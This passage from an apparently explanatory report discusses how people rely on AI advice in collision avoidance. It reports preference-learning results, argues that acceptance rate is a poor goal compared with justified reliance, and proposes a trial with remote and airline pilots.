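| First choice matched the system | 71.8% | 58.9% | 0.017 | 0.39 |
| Final choice matched the system | 85.9% | 72.3% | 0.003 | 0.45 |

The system predicted people worse when it had learned from their edits. The effect size was 0.39, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that the system had made better predictions for the person whose edits it had not learned from.

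Some of this difference may have come from the people in each group, so Ramon Alaman and colleagues trained both versions of the system for every participant. The average match with first choices was 67.5 per cent without the edits and 63.6 per cent with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.060). The edits therefore did not improve the average match, and they may have lowered it.

The smaller people's edits were, the more the system's predictions improved when it learned from them (r = −0.34, p = 0.023). In the group whose system had learned from edits, smaller edits also went with more agreement in the final choice (−0.50, p = 0.021) and fewer rejected recommendations (0.50, p = 0.020). This makes sense because a case close to the point where someone changes their mind reveals more about that point than a distant case does.

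These are only correlations. People with clear, stable preferences may both make smaller edits and be easier to predict. The measure of edit size is also indirect, because it compares the edited second choice with the original first choice, not with the second choice before the edit. Suppose each option has two scores, fuel and distance from the storm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first choice scores 0.4 and 0.5, and the second scores 0.9 and 0.9. If reducing the second option's fuel score to 0.85 reverses the preference, the edit is only 0.05, but the measure gives 0.60.

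Acceptance is also hard to interpret in these results. In the group whose system learned from original choices, people initially disagreed with the system in 28.2 per cent of cases and still disagreed in 14.1 per cent after seeing its recommendation, so they accepted the recommendation in about half of the cases where they had disagreed. In the other group, they accepted it in about a third. The system recommended only what it expected the person to choose, so someone who accepted might have been correcting a slip or giving up a real preference because of a bad prediction. The experiment cannot distinguish between these because, apart from the rules on fuel and the storm, no choice was right or wrong.

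### Why acceptance is a poor goal

If advice is sometimes wrong, an explanation can increase acceptance by making operators follow wrong advice as well. Suppose that a system gives 100 advisories, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and that the only alternative to each is the opposite manoeuvre. These results are invented:

| Explanation | Right advisories followed | Wrong advisories followed | Total followed | Right decisions |
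|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 4 | 76 | 78 |
| Persuasive | 81 | 9 | 90 | 82 |
| Informative | 81 | 3 | 84 | 88 |

Operators accept advice most often when given the persuasive explanation, but they make more correct decisions with the informative one. A contrastive explanation that mentions only the advantages of the chosen manoeuvre could well be persuasive in this sense.

Counting right decisions isn't enough either. The persuasive explanation leads to four more right decisions than no explanation, because most of the advice is right. But it also leads operators to follow five more wrong advisories, each of which might send an aircraft towards an intruder.

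Researchers therefore need to count both how often operators follow wrong advice and how often they override right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), on a task unrelated to collision avoidance, divides decisions into these two errors and two correct responses, following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Justified reliance means more correct responses and fewer errors. Overriding right advice can be the more common error. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 9 per cent of trials, but rejected right advice more often.

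### A trial of justified reliance

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, came close to such a test for collision avoidance. Participants in a simple ship simulation had a highly reliable but imperfect decision aid, which sometimes displayed a confidence level linked to the difficulty of the encounter. A confidence level can suggest when to doubt advice, but it does not give the reasons for that advice. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested how 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous ship's collision-avoidance system, and measured their situation awareness, workload and performance.

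Two studies from 2026 addressed collision avoidance directly, but neither tested justified reliance. Jose and colleagues asked ships' officers to rate contrastive explanations but ran no trials without those explanations. Stroeve and colleagues studied remote pilots but did not ask them to accept or reject advice.

A trial with remote pilots could work as follows:

1. **Right and wrong advice.** Researchers create pairs of similar encounters in which the advice is right in one and wrong in the other. The pilot must have a fair chance of noticing the error. For instance, the system might advise a descent because a faulty report puts the intruder 250 ft above, just after the intruder's pilot has given an altitude 300 ft below over the radio. An advisory that turns out badly only because the intruder later changes course should not count as wrong.
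2. **With and without reasons.** Each pilot sees some advisories alone, some with a reason such as "traffic above", and some with an equally short text that gives no reason. The last group shows whether any benefit comes from the reason or merely from having more text. The same method must produce the reasons for right and wrong advice.
3. **Realistic time pressure.** The encounter continues while the pilot reads, so that reading uses up time needed for the manoeuvre.
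4. **Separate scores.** Researchers count the four types of decision separately, and record the response time and the final distance between the aircraft, because a right decision can come too late. Afterwards, pilots predict the advice in new encounters, which tests understanding, and rate the explanations, which measures liking.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of information for an assistant that helps tower controllers at Alicante sequence aircraft. The levels take less than 5 seconds, less than 10 seconds, less than a minute, and one to five minutes to absorb, and the longest is for use after the shift. The length of the explanations in the trial could follow this scheme. A pilot who must respond within five seconds has time only for the first level,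 so the trial should test longer explanations in a briefing beforehand.

Such a trial would have to be large, because wrong advice must be rare. If half of the advisories were wrong, pilots would soon learn to distrust all of them. The NASA simulation had 16 pilots with 24 scripted encounters each, or 384 in total. If one advisory in ten were wrong, about 19 wrong advisories would come with reasons and 19 without. If reasons halved the share of wrong advisories that pilots followed, from 40 to 20 per cent, a trial would need about 82 wrong advisories per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming that each decision is independent. That would take nearly 70 pilots, and the third condition, with text that gives no reason, would require more.

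Airline pilots would need a different version of the trial, because they must normally follow a resolution advisory, and rewarding them for second-guessing TCAS could teach a dangerous habit. Their version should mainly measure how quickly and fully they follow correct advisories. It should include wrong advisories only where the rules allow pilots to refuse them, such as when a descent would take the aircraft into the ground.
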